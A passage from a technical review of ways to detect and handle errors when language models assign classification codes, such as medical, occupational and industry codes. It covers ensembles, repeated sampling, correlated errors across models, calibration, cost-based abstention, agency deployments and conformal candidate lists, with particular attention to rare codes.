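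About 25 experts assigned new codes to roughly 30,000 of these difficult cases. Language models then coded the same cases. Each prompt contained the business's description, its old code, and the candidate new codes with their official explanatory notes. Each model had to return one candidate, a confidence score between 0 and 1, and a judgement on whether the description gave enough information to assign a code.

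Insee calls this a three-model ensemble, but two of the three were the same Qwen model with and without step-by-step reasoning. The third was Google's Gemma 4. Insee's presentation of the project gives these accuracies:

| Run | All cases | Cases the model marked as codable | Cases whose true code was a candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 75.2% | 78.3% | 83.3% |
| Qwen with reasoning | 75.7% | 80.4% | 84.1% |
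| Gemma | 75.2% | 80.0% | 83.5% |
| Majority vote | 78.3% | – | 86.9% |

Stated confidence was a poor filter. The models were overconfident in every run, and the confidence values for right and wrong answers overlapped. Raising the threshold reduced the number of coded cases faster than it improved precision. The models' yes-or-no judgement of whether a description could be coded was a slightly better filter, with accuracy three to five points higher on the cases they marked as codable.

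The majority vote was right on 86.9% of the cases whose true code was a candidate. If the three runs had made errors independently, it would have been right on about 93%. Two of the runs used the same model, which probably explains part of the gap. The vote also required three passes through the data, one of them about ten times slower than the others.

Some errors could not be detected by any of these signals. In about 10% of cases the true code was not among the candidates, which Insee attributes to wrong old codes. Some reference codes are also debatable. When three experts coded the same cases independently, all three agreed in only 62% of cases, although at least two agreed in 96%.

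Insee then relabeled about a million descriptions and retrained its classifier, which reached about 80% accuracy, similar to the old classifier. The new labels were distributed across codes much like the experts' labels. Rare codes make up so little of the total that this hardly tests them, and Insee published no results by code frequency.

### Agreement across repeated samples

Another approach is to run the same prompt several times, with some randomness, and see how often the answers agree. Ten runs cost ten times as much as one. Semantic entropy refines this by grouping answers that mean the same thing before measuring their spread:

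semantic entropy = −Σ p × log(p), where p is the share of answers in each group

If ten runs on the broken wrist return S52.501A six times, S52.502A three times and S52.531A once, the entropy is 0.90. If all ten agree, it is 0. Grouping answers by meaning matters for free text, where "broken wrist" and "wrist fracture" should count as one answer. Two different full codes normally have different meanings, so with codes the method does little more than count how often each one appears. The disagreements are still useful to a reviewer, who can see in this example that it is unclear which wrist is broken.

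The tests so far use general questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers from models in the GPT-4.1 family, with 50 samples per question. The correlation between agreement among samples and a correct majority answer ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. On 77% of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of samples, and 48% of those answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent, and 36% of its high-agreement answers were wrong. In a comparison on 50 questions, agreement predicted correctness slightly better than stated confidence, but the sample was too small to establish a difference.

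*HalluScan* (2026) found a similar pattern in 600 responses. Hallucinations appeared in 73% of the eighth of responses with the lowest agreement, and still appeared in 36% of the eighth with the highest. The rate differed much more by subject, at 2.5% for common-sense questions and 93% for scientific ones. A pooled result could therefore reflect differences between subjects, just as a pooled AUROC for codes could reflect differences between frequency bands.

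Repeated sampling has the same limit as token probabilities for detecting a missed rare item. An accurate model would write the rare sibling code in about one run in six on each of the 240 notes, so the 40 wrong answers would show no more disagreement between runs than the 200 right ones.

### Why different models agree on the wrong code

Using models from different companies is only a partial remedy, because their errors overlap too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

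*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* reports an even larger overlap. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim:

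false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The formula shows why agreement is less informative for rare codes. Suppose two models each have the invented workload's error rates, 5% on common items and 50% on rare ones, with a correlation of 0.3, and that they return the same code when both are wrong.

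| True code | Both wrong | Share of one model's errors that the other exposes | Share of agreed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 1.7% | 67% | 1.8% |
| Rare | 32.5% | 35% | 50% |

When the models agree on a rare item, they are wrong half the time. Each model is wrong on half of the rare items, so both are right exactly as often as both are wrong, however correlated their errors are.

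The assumption that models return the same wrong code is generally pessimistic, but it fits missed rare items well. Models trained on similar text have also learned which codes are common. Every accurate model returns the common sibling for all 240 ambiguous notes, so the models agree on the 40 wrong answers as well as the 200 right ones.

Choosing models from different families does little to reduce false agreement. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models and found that, with one way of reading the models' internal states, mixing families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26 but lowered false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading those states, false agreement rose slightly.

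Combining methods that fail for different reasons may work better. A classifier would assign the common code to all 240 notes, while a search that ignores frequency would rank the rare one higher. A reviewer would then check all 240 because the methods disagree, and would find the 40 errors if the full record contained more evidence. That is a lot of reviewing for 40 errors, and none of these studies tested this combination.

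Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that needs no reference codes, which are often unavailable for rare categories. It presents a claim and its opposite to a model separately. If the model accepts both, it must be wrong about one. For example, a coding system could ask in separate prompts whether a single fracture is in the right arm and whether it is in the left. The check misses consistent errors, such as accepting the wrong arm and rejecting the correct one. Contradictions revealed between 5% and 78% of the shared errors, depending on the model and method.

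### Comparing the description with the text

A program can look up a code's official description and compare it with the original text. The description should come from the code list itself, because models often cannot reproduce it, even for codes they wrote correctly. This check takes little work and applies equally to rare and common codes, since both have descriptions.

Asking a model for both a code and its description, then comparing that description with the official one, is most reliable for catching codes the model has misremembered. Yuan and colleagues show a case in which the model wrote the correct description next to the wrong code, a mismatch this comparison would catch. It cannot catch a misreading of the note, because the code and description would then match even though both were wrong.

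Missed rare items are harder to detect because the description of a common code often fits the text loosely. For example, "unspecified fracture of the lower end of right radius" is compatible with a note that describes a Colles' fracture, so the error appears only when someone compares that code with the more specific one. None of these studies measured the AUROC of this check on its own.

### A separate verifier

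A verifier is a second model call that checks whether a proposed code fits the text. A hospital stay with 16 codes may need 16 such calls. Yuan and colleagues' verifier usually picked the right code from a list, but the list always included the right code, which may not be true in real use.

Models are much worse at rejecting every option. In *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors*, 33 models struggled to return an empty answer when no search result was good enough, even with instructions to do so in the prompt. This matters most for codes that searches often miss, because when the right code is missing, the verifier has only wrong codes to choose from.

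A verifier that checks one code at a time can also miss some errors. Yuan and colleagues describe a patient with a displaced spinal disc and difficulty walking. The note supports a code for each, but the disc explains the symptom, so coders should not report the symptom separately. In another case, a model assigned a diabetes code after mistaking an ordinary haemoglobin result for haemoglobin A1c, a test used to diagnose diabetes. A verifier could misread the result in the same way.

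Agents that check their own work have similar trouble. Yock and colleagues conclude that reading a code's full entry "provides no filtering signal". Their agents submitted fewer than 4% of the candidates they found, yet only 36–56% of the submitted codes were right. The order in which an agent finds codes is only a weak signal, as described earlier.

A verifier can improve calibration while making errors harder to find, because confidence can match accuracy on average and still rank right and wrong answers badly. *Multi-Agent Reasoning with Consistency Verification Improves Uncertainty Calibration in Medical MCQA* (2026) added a verification step to a system of several models answering medical questions, and the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank by 40–73%. But adding the step to a single model lowered AUROC, which measures this ranking, on three of four datasets.

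### Internal-state probes

A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally, to predict whether its answer is wrong. Running a probe takes little compute, but training one requires access to the model's internals and usually a set of answers already marked right or wrong.

Detection performance varies by subject and dataset. *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026) reached an AUROC of about 0.75 on two general benchmarks with a small Llama model. In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026), the best internal scores for the most severe errors reached 0.92 in mathematics, 0.75 in history and 0.65 in counting. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to find false claims that two models had both accepted. Its AUROC was 0.82 on familiar datasets but 0.64–0.66 on new ones. A probe for rare codes would also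 be used on unfamiliar data, because most of its labelled examples would come from common codes.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) suggests that they largely don't, because a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling something familiar, not whether its answer is true. The researchers divided wrong answers into those built on a familiar association with the subject and those with no such basis. They used Wikipedia page views to measure how well known each subject was.

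| Llama 3 8B's answers | Least-viewed subjects | Most-viewed subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 52% |
| Wrong, from a familiar association | 1% | 14% |
| Wrong, with no such association | 94% | 34% |

In the study, wrong answers based on a familiar association looked much like correct answers inside the model, while other wrong answers were easier to distinguish. A probe might therefore detect when a model invents an identifier for an obscure term. Giving a rare item a common code is probably more like an error based on a familiar association, because the text is strongly associated with the common code. These are inferences from results on general facts, since the study did not involve code lists.

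### Outside facts

Some evidence does not depend on the model's confidence. As described earlier, exposure features such as the number of annotations predict well which HPO identifiers a model will fail to recall. This is the only signal with strong results on rare entries. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) studies a related signal, how often word sequences appear in a model's training text. Outsiders can count these only if the developer releases the text.

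Whether frequency helps detect invented codes depends on what is counted. For SNOMED CT, *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* found no significant correlation between how often a phrase occurred in discharge summaries and how often models invented an identifier for it. Counting how often a model outputs an identifier did not help either, because many real identifiers and many invented ones appear only rarely.

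Frequency worked well for HPO partly because the researchers knew which term they were asking about. In ordinary coding, only the assigned code is known. If that code is rare, frequency is a useful warning, since most of the rare codes that Yock and colleagues' agent submitted were wrong. But when an item that should get a rare code is given a common one, the same rule marks it as safe.

Finding those items requires facts that distinguish the common code from its rare alternatives. The location of a sighting can show that a snipe was recorded under an outdated name, and a prescription for a drug used only in a rare disease could cast doubt on a common diagnosis. Such a fact can separate the 40 notes from the 200 even when their wording is identical, but someone has to know which fact to look for. None of these studies measured how many errors such checks would catch.

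## Calibration and abstention for rare codes

Coding systems use confidence scores to show users how far to trust an answer and to choose which items to pass to a person. Agencies usually tune both uses on averages over all items, which rare codes barely affect.

### Measuring calibration error

The standard measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers group answers into bins by stated confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that are right:

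ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |share right in bin − average confidence in bin|

If the answers in a bin have an average confidence of 90% but 80% of them are right, the gap for that bin is 10 percentage points.

Suppose a system states 94.1% confidence for every item in the invented workload of 10,000 items. All the answers then fall into one bin, and because 94.1% of them are right, the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero.

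| True code | Items | Stated confidence | Share right | Confidence minus share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 9,800 | 94.1% | 95.0% | −0.9 points |
| Rare | 200 | 94.1% | 50.0% | +44.1 points |
| All | 10,000 | 94.1% | 94.1% | 0 |

The small understatement on 9,800 items exactly cancels the large overstatement on 200.

A per-class ECE reveals the problem because it measures the gap separately for each code or group of codes. The result depends heavily on whether items are grouped by true code or assigned code. Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, define the measure by predicted class but calculate it by true class. In the invented workload, one version can show confidence that is too low while the other shows confidence that is too high. In the earlier case where every missed rare item receives a common code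 and no common item receives a rare one, precision on the rare codes is 100%. A confidence of 94.1% on the rare codes is then 5.9 points too low when items are grouped by assigned code, but 44.1 points too high when they are grouped by true code.

Grouping by true code can also show a large gap between confidence and accuracy for a perfectly calibrated model. Suppose 6% of patients have a disease, and a model with no useful evidence states with 94% confidence that each patient does not have it. The model is right 94% of the time but wrong about every patient who has the disease, so the gap for those patients is 94 points. Recalibration cannot close that gap without evidence that distinguishes the patients. Per-class ECE by true code therefore measures harm to rare items well, but it is a poor guide to whether the confidence scores need correcting.

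Items can be sorted by the rarity of their true code only in tests, because nobody knows the true code of a new item. *Exploring Selective Retrieval-Augmentation for Long-Tail Legal Text Classification* (2025) used the true labels at test time to identify texts in infrequent classes, and acknowledges that this is unrealistic in deployment. A deployed system has only the text, the assigned code and the scores of the codes it rejected.

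### One temperature for every code

The most popular correction for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) brought into wide use. It raises every probability to the same power and rescales the results to add up to 1:

new probability of code i = pᵢ^β / Σ pⱼ^β

The temperature is 1/β. A temperature of 2 changes probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2% to 69%, 21% and 10%. Developers choose the temperature using a calibration set, which contains items with known codes that the model did not train on. They pick the value that makes those codes most probable overall. The order of the codes stays the same, so the system still assigns the same code to each item. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that no other correction in the same family (linear scalers) has this property.

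A single temperature cannot correct the confidence on both common and rare items when their error rates differ. The system in the table should assign 95% confidence to common items and 50% to rare ones, but any temperature that lowers the confidence on rare items lowers it equally on common items with the same scores. Common items also dominate the fit because they make up 98% of the calibration set.

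More flexible corrections need more data. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) describes a variant with a separate temperature for each class. Matrix scaling adjusts each code's score using the scores of all the others. It would need about 681 million parameters for the 26,096 codes in MIMIC-IV.

Three examples of a code are too few to fit even one parameter, such as a temperature. Mattei and Loureiro show that if a model gets every item in the calibration set right, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which raises the confidence of every answer to 100%. A system that got all three examples of a rare code right would therefore become completely confident about that code. They suggest forbidding any temperature that raises confidence, or smoothing the calibration data slightly.

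Temperature scaling also does little to improve the choice of which items to review. That choice depends on how the scores rank the items, and such corrections rarely change the ranking (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025, *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*).

In *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (Gupta, 2026), GPT-4o-mini, given worked examples in the prompt, stated 100% confidence for all 1,000 test tickets but got only 45.9% of them right. Gupta then applied isotonic regression, which replaces each confidence level with the share of right answers at that level in a calibration set, adjusted so that higher stated confidence never maps to a lower value. This changed every ticket's confidence from 100% to 48%. The model was then well calibrated, but its AUROC was still 0.5 because every ticket had the same score.

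### Calibrating with a handful of examples

Correcting confidence separately for rare and common assigned codes can change the ranking, because it can lower confidence in one group without changing it in the other. The two groups can differ widely in precision, as they did by 36 points for Claude Opus 4.6 with tools.

The simplest approach is to calibrate by frequency band. If reviewers check 100 answers with rare codes and find 50 right, the accuracy estimate for the band has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, even if no single code appears more than twice. But every code in the band gets the same correction, although some rare codes are much easier to assign correctly than others.

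Developers can also pool codes by their place in the hierarchy. Codes for fractures of the lower radius share wording and endings, so a system that confuses left and right on one of them will probably confuse them on the others. Residual codes are an exception, because a code for "other" fractures may have more in common with "other" codes elsewhere on the list than with its siblings.

A third option, shrinkage, combines a code's own record with that of its group:

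estimate = (right answers for the code + m × group's share right) / (checked answers for the code + m)

The group's record carries the same weight as m checked answers. In the table, m is 10 and half the group's answers are right.

| Checked answers for the code | Right | Raw share | Estimate after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 50% |
| 3 | 0 | 0% | 38% |
| 3 | 3 | 100% | 62% |
| 300 | 270 | 90% | 89% |

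The group's record largely determines the estimate when a code has few checked answers and hardly affects it when the code has hundreds. An m of 10 is reasonable if the true shares for most codes lie within about 15 points of the group's average, but m should be smaller if the codes vary more than that. The group can be a frequency band, a branch of the hierarchy, or both in turn, with each code shrunk toward its category and each category toward its chapter.

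These are standard statistical methods, but none of these calibration studies tests them on codes with only a few examples. The methods also give too much confidence to missed rare items, because these items carry a common code and receive the high confidence justified by that code's other items. Grouping items by whether a rare code was a close second choice would partly correct this. The 240 ambiguous notes in the earlier example would be one such group. If the system stated 95% confidence in the common code for these notes, checks would show that 83% was more accurate.

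### Deriving the threshold from costs

Once confidence is reasonably accurate, costs determine when to abstain. Let p be the probability that the answer is right, r the cost of a review and w the cost of a wrong code. A right answer costs nothing, and for now we can assume that reviewers always find the right code. Answering has an expected cost of (1 − p) × w, so the system should answer only when

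(1 − p) × w < r, or p > 1 − r/w

This is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who worked on it in papers from 1957 and 1970. If a wrong code costs five times as much as a review, the threshold is 80%. If it costs 50 times as much, the threshold is 98%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule only requires knowing which side of the threshold the probability is on. This helps with rare codes, since a few dozen checks may show that a group's accuracy is well below 80% without settling whether it is 40% or 55%.

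Some errors on a code list are more serious than others, so one threshold for the whole list is rarely right. *Making Reliable and Flexible Decisions in Long-tailed Classification* (2025) notes that the penalty for confusing two classes often depends on what the classes mean. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) sets out the general form of Chow's rule, which compares the penalty for abstaining with the expected loss over all the possible true classes. For each of the 240 ambiguous notes, the common code has a probability of 83% and the rare one 17%. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a review and 5 for wrongly assigning the rare code.

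| Action on each note | Expected cost if missing the rare code costs 5 | Expected cost if missing it costs 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Assign the common code | 0.8 | 8.3 |
| Assign the rare code | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Send to a reviewer | 1.0 | 1.0 |

In the middle column, the system should assign the common code. In the last column, it should send all 240 notes to a reviewer, even though the common code is just as likely to be right. The threshold for assigning a common code should therefore depend on which rare codes it might wrongly replace. A hospital could set a high threshold for a common diagnosis that resembles a rare but treatable disease, and a lower one for a diagnosis whose related rare diagnoses lead to the same treatment and payment.

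Poor probability estimates are another reason to vary the threshold. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that Chow assumed the probabilities were known, and that Fumera and colleagues found Chow's rule performed badly when the estimates were far off. Fumera and colleagues proposed separate thresholds for different classes. But with three examples of a code, tuning its threshold is as unreliable as fitting its temperature, so it makes more sense to calibrate by group and set the threshold from the error costs. If nobody can agree on those costs, an agency can limit how many items of each class the system rejects, as *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) does for two classes.

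Gupta tested the cost rule on support tickets in eight categories, with a wrong category costing five times as much as a human decision. A simple trained classifier was wrong on 15.3% of tickets when it answered all of them. The best threshold on the calibration data was 60%, not the theoretical 80%, probably because the classifier was underconfident. With that threshold, wrong answers fell to 3.5% of tickets and the average cost fell by 38%. The costs imply that about 30% of tickets went to a person.

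The language models in the same study were much less accurate, since their prompts gave only category names and at most 24 examples. After recalibration, seven of the eight set-ups did not reach the 80% threshold on any ticket, and the other answered 19 out of 1,000. Abstention kept these systems from doing harm but did not make them useful. Training a language model to abstain may not add much either. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) found that the apparent benefit of such training comes largely from better answers rather than better decisions about when to withhold them.

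### Error against answered share

A system that abstains more should make fewer errors on the items it still answers. Researchers plot this as a curve, with the share of items answered on one axis and the error rate among those items on the other. If confidence scores ranked every correct answer above every error, the system in the invented workload could answer 94.1% of items without an error. In practice, some errors have high confidence, so the error rate starts to rise before that point.

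The curve for all items can improve while the curve for rare codes gets worse. Suppose the system passes its 1,000 least confident answers to a person, and these include the errors the detector caught in the earlier example, which were 80% of the errors on common items and 30% of the errors on rare ones. They also include 40 of the 100 correct answers on rare items, because the system is often unsure of those too.

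| True code | Passed to a person | Answered | Wrong among answered | Error rate before | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 930 | 8,870 | 98 | 5.0% | 1.1% |
| Rare | 70 | 130 | 70 | 50.0% | 53.8% |
| All | 1,000 | 9,000 | 168 | 5.9% | 1.9% |

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues observed this effect in real data in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020). They tested five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text in which a misleading cue usually accompanies the right label, and looked at the groups for which the cue fails. Abstention raised average accuracy on all five. On a hair-colour task, accuracy for the worst group fell as the system abstained more. Three other datasets gave mixed results. On the fifth, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, halving the share of cases answered raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group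 and from 77% to 95% for the second worst. In general, the worst groups did less well than they would have if the system had withheld the same numbers of right and wrong answers without regard to group.

Jones and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. Under certain assumptions about how confidence is distributed, as a model abstains more, its accuracy rises steadily for groups that start above 50% and falls steadily for groups that start below. Rare codes often start below 50%, as they did for Claude Opus 4.6 in Yock and colleagues' test. When Jones and colleagues trained models to be similarly accurate on all groups before any abstention, abstaining helped every group. That training requires group labels, which developers can create for a code list by counting how often each code occurs in the training data.

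Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Reject Meets Long-Tail Learning*, studied rare classes directly, using photographs. They treated classes with 20 or fewer training images as the tail and found that Chow's rule with a single threshold worked much worse on the tail than on the other classes. They derived the best rule for balanced error, which gives the tail and the other classes equal weight. This rule multiplies each class's probability by a weight for its group, which is larger when the group makes up a smaller share of the answered items. It abstains if the highest weighted probability falls below a threshold that depends on all the class probabilities. The method lowered balanced error and narrowed the gap between the groups without retraining the classifier. It could suit code lists because, with only two groups, it has few parameters to fit. However, balanced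 error still underweights false positives on rare codes.

### When abstention makes results worse

The closest medical evidence comes from Lechuga López and colleagues, who predicted 25 conditions in intensive-care patients using MIMIC-IV data from a Boston hospital. Their models used monitoring data and chest X-rays rather than clinical notes, and even the least common conditions were far more frequent than a code with three examples. The researchers withheld the most uncertain predictions and measured AUROC on the rest. This AUROC measures how well the models separate patients with a condition from those without it, not right answers from wrong ones.

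| Model, average over 25 conditions | AUROC, all patients | AUROC with abstention, averaged over thresholds | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedFuse (monitoring data and X-rays) | 0.739 | 0.705 | 2.1 |
| With temperature scaling | 0.739 | 0.705 | 2.0 |
| With extra training weight on rare labels | 0.742 | 0.764 | 4.9 |

Abstention lowered AUROC for the basic model when it should have raised it. The decline was concentrated in under-represented conditions, and for one condition AUROC fell from 0.856 to 0.560. The overall ECE was low and did not reflect this decline. Temperature scaling changed almost nothing. Extra weight on rare labels reduced the calibration error for patients who had the condition, and the average in the table improved, but Lechuga López and colleagues describe the gains as small, uneven across conditions and rarely statistically significant. They conclude that better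 calibration was not enough to make abstention reliable.

Part of the decline in AUROC may come from measuring it only on the patients the model keeps. If a model's probabilities for a rare condition range from 1% to 40%, the patients closest to 40% have the most uncertain predictions and are also the most likely to have the condition. Passing them to a doctor is sensible, but the patients who remain are harder to rank, so AUROC falls. A fairer test would also count the cases that doctors then find. The remaining patients are still a concern, because any who have the condition have received a confident wrong answer.

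### Thresholds at statistics agencies

Each year, the US Census Bureau assigns codes to more than two million descriptions of jobs and industries from the American Community Survey. *From Legacy Autocoders to Large Language Models* (Beckhusen, Laughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes the system built on Meta's Llama that replaced the Bureau's older automatic coder in late 2025. The model predicts industry and occupation together and can choose only from the official lists. A threshold of 0.82 gives an error rate of about 6%, the maximum the Bureau allows its human coders. The share of cases in which the system assigns both codes rose from 28% to 52%, so about 500,000 fewer cases a year go to clerks.

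Under Chow's rule, a threshold of 0.82 would be right if an error were about 5.6 times as bad as a review. Using that threshold for every code assumes that the ratio is the same for all of them. A system can also match the clerks' error rate but make different errors, because correct answers on easy items can offset many wrong answers on others. For example, a system that gets 98% of 9,000 easy items right can answer about 800 more with only 50% accuracy and still have an error rate of 6%. Beckhusen and colleagues plan to improve the codes that the system most often refers to clerks. They report no accuracy for rare codes, and a rare job that the system confidently miscodes would not be among the referrals.

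Statistics Norway set its threshold in a similar way for its 2022 household budget survey, which sorts purchases into about 300 categories. Its classifier was right on 63% of items overall. The agency chose a threshold above which 90% of answers were right, roughly the rate at which two human coders agree, which let it code 38% of items automatically. Adding the name of the shop hardly changed overall accuracy, but in a comparison it raised the share that could be coded automatically from 15% to 37%. Extra information can therefore make it easier to tell reliable answers from doubtful ones, even when it corrects few of them.

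The agency published no results for rare categories. In later experiments with language models, it chose overall accuracy because a balanced measure would give uncommon, difficult items too much weight when the goal was to reduce manual work. This is reasonable for estimating labour costs, but overall accuracy does not show whether spending on an uncommon product is assigned to the right category.

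### Asking a follow-up question

Sometimes the text lacks the information needed to choose a code, and a reviewer who sees only that text cannot choose one either. A survey can instead collect more detail from the respondent. The Office for National Statistics' *Survey Assist*, a British system still in development, first looks for a direct match between the answer and an industry code, which it finds for "primary school". If there is no direct match, as with "school", a search proposes candidate codes, and Google's Gemini writes a question to distinguish between them. The prototype asks one open question and one closed question.

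*SOCbot* (2026) describes a similar system for occupations. The system codes the job title during the interview and, if the title is not specific enough, asks about tasks, industry or qualifications. It is about as reliable as trained human coders.

Follow-up questions could help with rare codes more than adjusting the threshold in any way, because the answers can separate cases with identical wording. A question about skill level, for instance, could separate the bookkeepers from the clerks in the occupational data. But the system has to detect that the first answer is ambiguous, so someone in a rare occupation who gives a job title that matches a common one may never get a follow-up question.

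Neither source reports results for rare codes. The Office for National Statistics tests its system against thousands of clerk-coded responses, but does not plan to have clerks review the codes once the system is in use. Instead, it will rerun a fixed set of coded answers at intervals. This can show whether overall accuracy has changed after a model update, but the set will contain few examples of most rare codes unless the agency adds them deliberately.

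### How reviewers respond

Cost calculations usually assume that a person who receives an item from an abstaining system treats it like any other item. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians in nine US states. Each clinician decided how to treat patients with acute breathing failure, which can have several causes at once. An AI system offered a prediction for each of three causes. For some clinicians, it withheld the predictions likely to be wrong and displayed a message deferring to the clinician. The figures cover only the decisions for which the AI's prediction was likely to be wrong.

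| Clinicians' treatment decisions | Accuracy | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| With the AI's predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| With those predictions withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Wrong suggestions harmed the clinicians' decisions. Withholding them brought unnecessary treatment back to its original level, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they had originally. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the abstention message as a sign that the condition was absent, or paid more attention to the causes for which the AI did show a prediction. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had not used such tools before and by 2 points among those who had, though the study was too small to compare these groups reliably.

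Medical coders may react differently, but they face a similar situation. A coder who receives 15 suggested codes and one passage marked as undecided may leave that passage uncoded, so the abstention would become an omission. If the system displays a common code as its best guess, the coder may accept it. A safer display would show that the passage probably needs a code and require a decision before the coder can finish the record, although this study did not test this design.

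Reviewer errors also change the threshold. If reviewers are wrong with probability e, and their errors cost as much as the system's, a review costs r + e × w, and the system should answer when

p > 1 − r/w − e

If a wrong code costs five times as much as a review, a reviewer error rate of 6% lowers the threshold from 80% to 74%. An error rate of 38%, the rate for the clinicians working without AI, lowers the threshold to 42%. Human coders also have little practice with rare codes, so they may make far more errors on them than on average. A high threshold for rare codes is worthwhile only if reviewers have the time, records or expertise to do better than the system on those codes, and none of these agencies has published the figures needed to check this.

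## Candidate lists and broader codes instead of one answer

When the choice between two codes is uncertain, a system can return both as a candidate list, or return the broader code that contains them, instead of guessing or abstaining. A reviewer then starts with most of the code list already ruled out.

### How split conformal prediction works

The simplest candidate list has a fixed length, such as the model's top five codes, but this tells the user nothing about how often the right code is among them. Conformal prediction instead varies the length so that the list contains the true code with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The usual version, split conformal prediction, works with any trained model that scores every code. It also needs a calibration set. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, set out the procedure:

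1. For each calibration item, subtract the model's probability for the true code from 1. A high score means that the model gave the true code a low probability.
2. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest. For 90% coverage, the threshold is the score at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.
3. For a new text, score every code in the same way and return all those at or below the threshold.

Suppose an agency has 19 job descriptions with known codes, and the five highest scores are 0.57, 0.66, 0.74, 0.85 and 0.97. The position is 0.9 × 20 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th-lowest score, 0.85. Each list then contains every code with a probability of at least 15%. If the model gives a new description probabilities of 55% for bookkeeping clerk, 30% for bookkeeper and 10% for payroll clerk, the list contains the first two.

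The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that every order of the 19 calibration items and the new one is equally likely. The score of the new item's true code is then equally likely to take any rank among the 20 scores. It has an 18/20, or 90%, chance of being one of the lowest 18, and in all those cases the code is on the list. This holds however bad the model is, although a bad model produces long lists. The "true" code here is the reference code, so any errors in the human coding carry over to the guarantee.

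Exchangeability fails if the calibration items come from a different hospital than the new items, or if a new edition of the code list changes what the codes mean. It also fails if someone picks the calibration items to balance the codes. Ding and colleagues had to divide one of their image collections again because its published validation set had three images of every species. The procedure also assumes that each item has one true code. This suits occupations, tariffs and species, but a discharge summary with 16 codes would need a different version of the procedure or a separate list for each diagnosis.

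### Why rare codes drop out

A candidate list can catch rare items that a single answer would miss. In the earlier example of 240 ambiguous notes, the common code had a probability of 83% and the rare one 17%. A cut-off of 15% keeps both codes on every list, but a cut-off of 20% removes the rare code from all 240.

The guarantee does not prevent this, because it applies only to average coverage across all items. In the invented workload, rare codes account for 200 of 10,000 items. If the lists covered 92% of the common items and never included a rare code, overall coverage would still be just over 90%.

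One remedy is to compute a separate threshold for each code from its own calibration items. This guarantees 90% coverage for every code, but a code needs at least nine examples to get a finite threshold, or 19 for 95% coverage. With eight examples, the threshold's position is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, which rounds up to 9, but there are only eight scores. The threshold is then infinite, and the code goes on every list regardless of the text. With nine examples, the threshold is the highest score, so a single item with a wrong reference code can set it. With three, a finite threshold can guarantee at most 75% coverage.

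Most medical codes would fail this test. About three quarters of the codes in MIMIC-IV occur ten times or fewer in the training data, and calibration sets are usually smaller than training sets. Separate thresholds would therefore put thousands of codes on every list.

### Results on plant and animal images

Ding and colleagues tested these methods on photographs, so their results are only an indirect guide to text. Pl@ntNet-300K has 1,081 plant species, and iNaturalist-2018 has 8,142 species of plants and animals. The table shows results for Pl@ntNet-300K with a target of 90%.

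| Method | Average list length | Species covered half the time or less | Average coverage per species | Coverage over all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold (standard) | 1.57 | 421 | 52.5% | 90.7% |
| Separate threshold per species | 780 | 0 | 97.6% | 91.2% |
| Prevalence-adjusted score | 2.57 | 180 | 75.5% | 90.2% |
| Interpolated threshold, τ = 0.9 | 2.24 | 268 | 67.1% | 90.1% |
| Interpolated threshold, τ = 0.999 | 7.58 | 106 | 85.6% | 90.8% |

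(The paper's text gives τ as 0.99 for the last row.)

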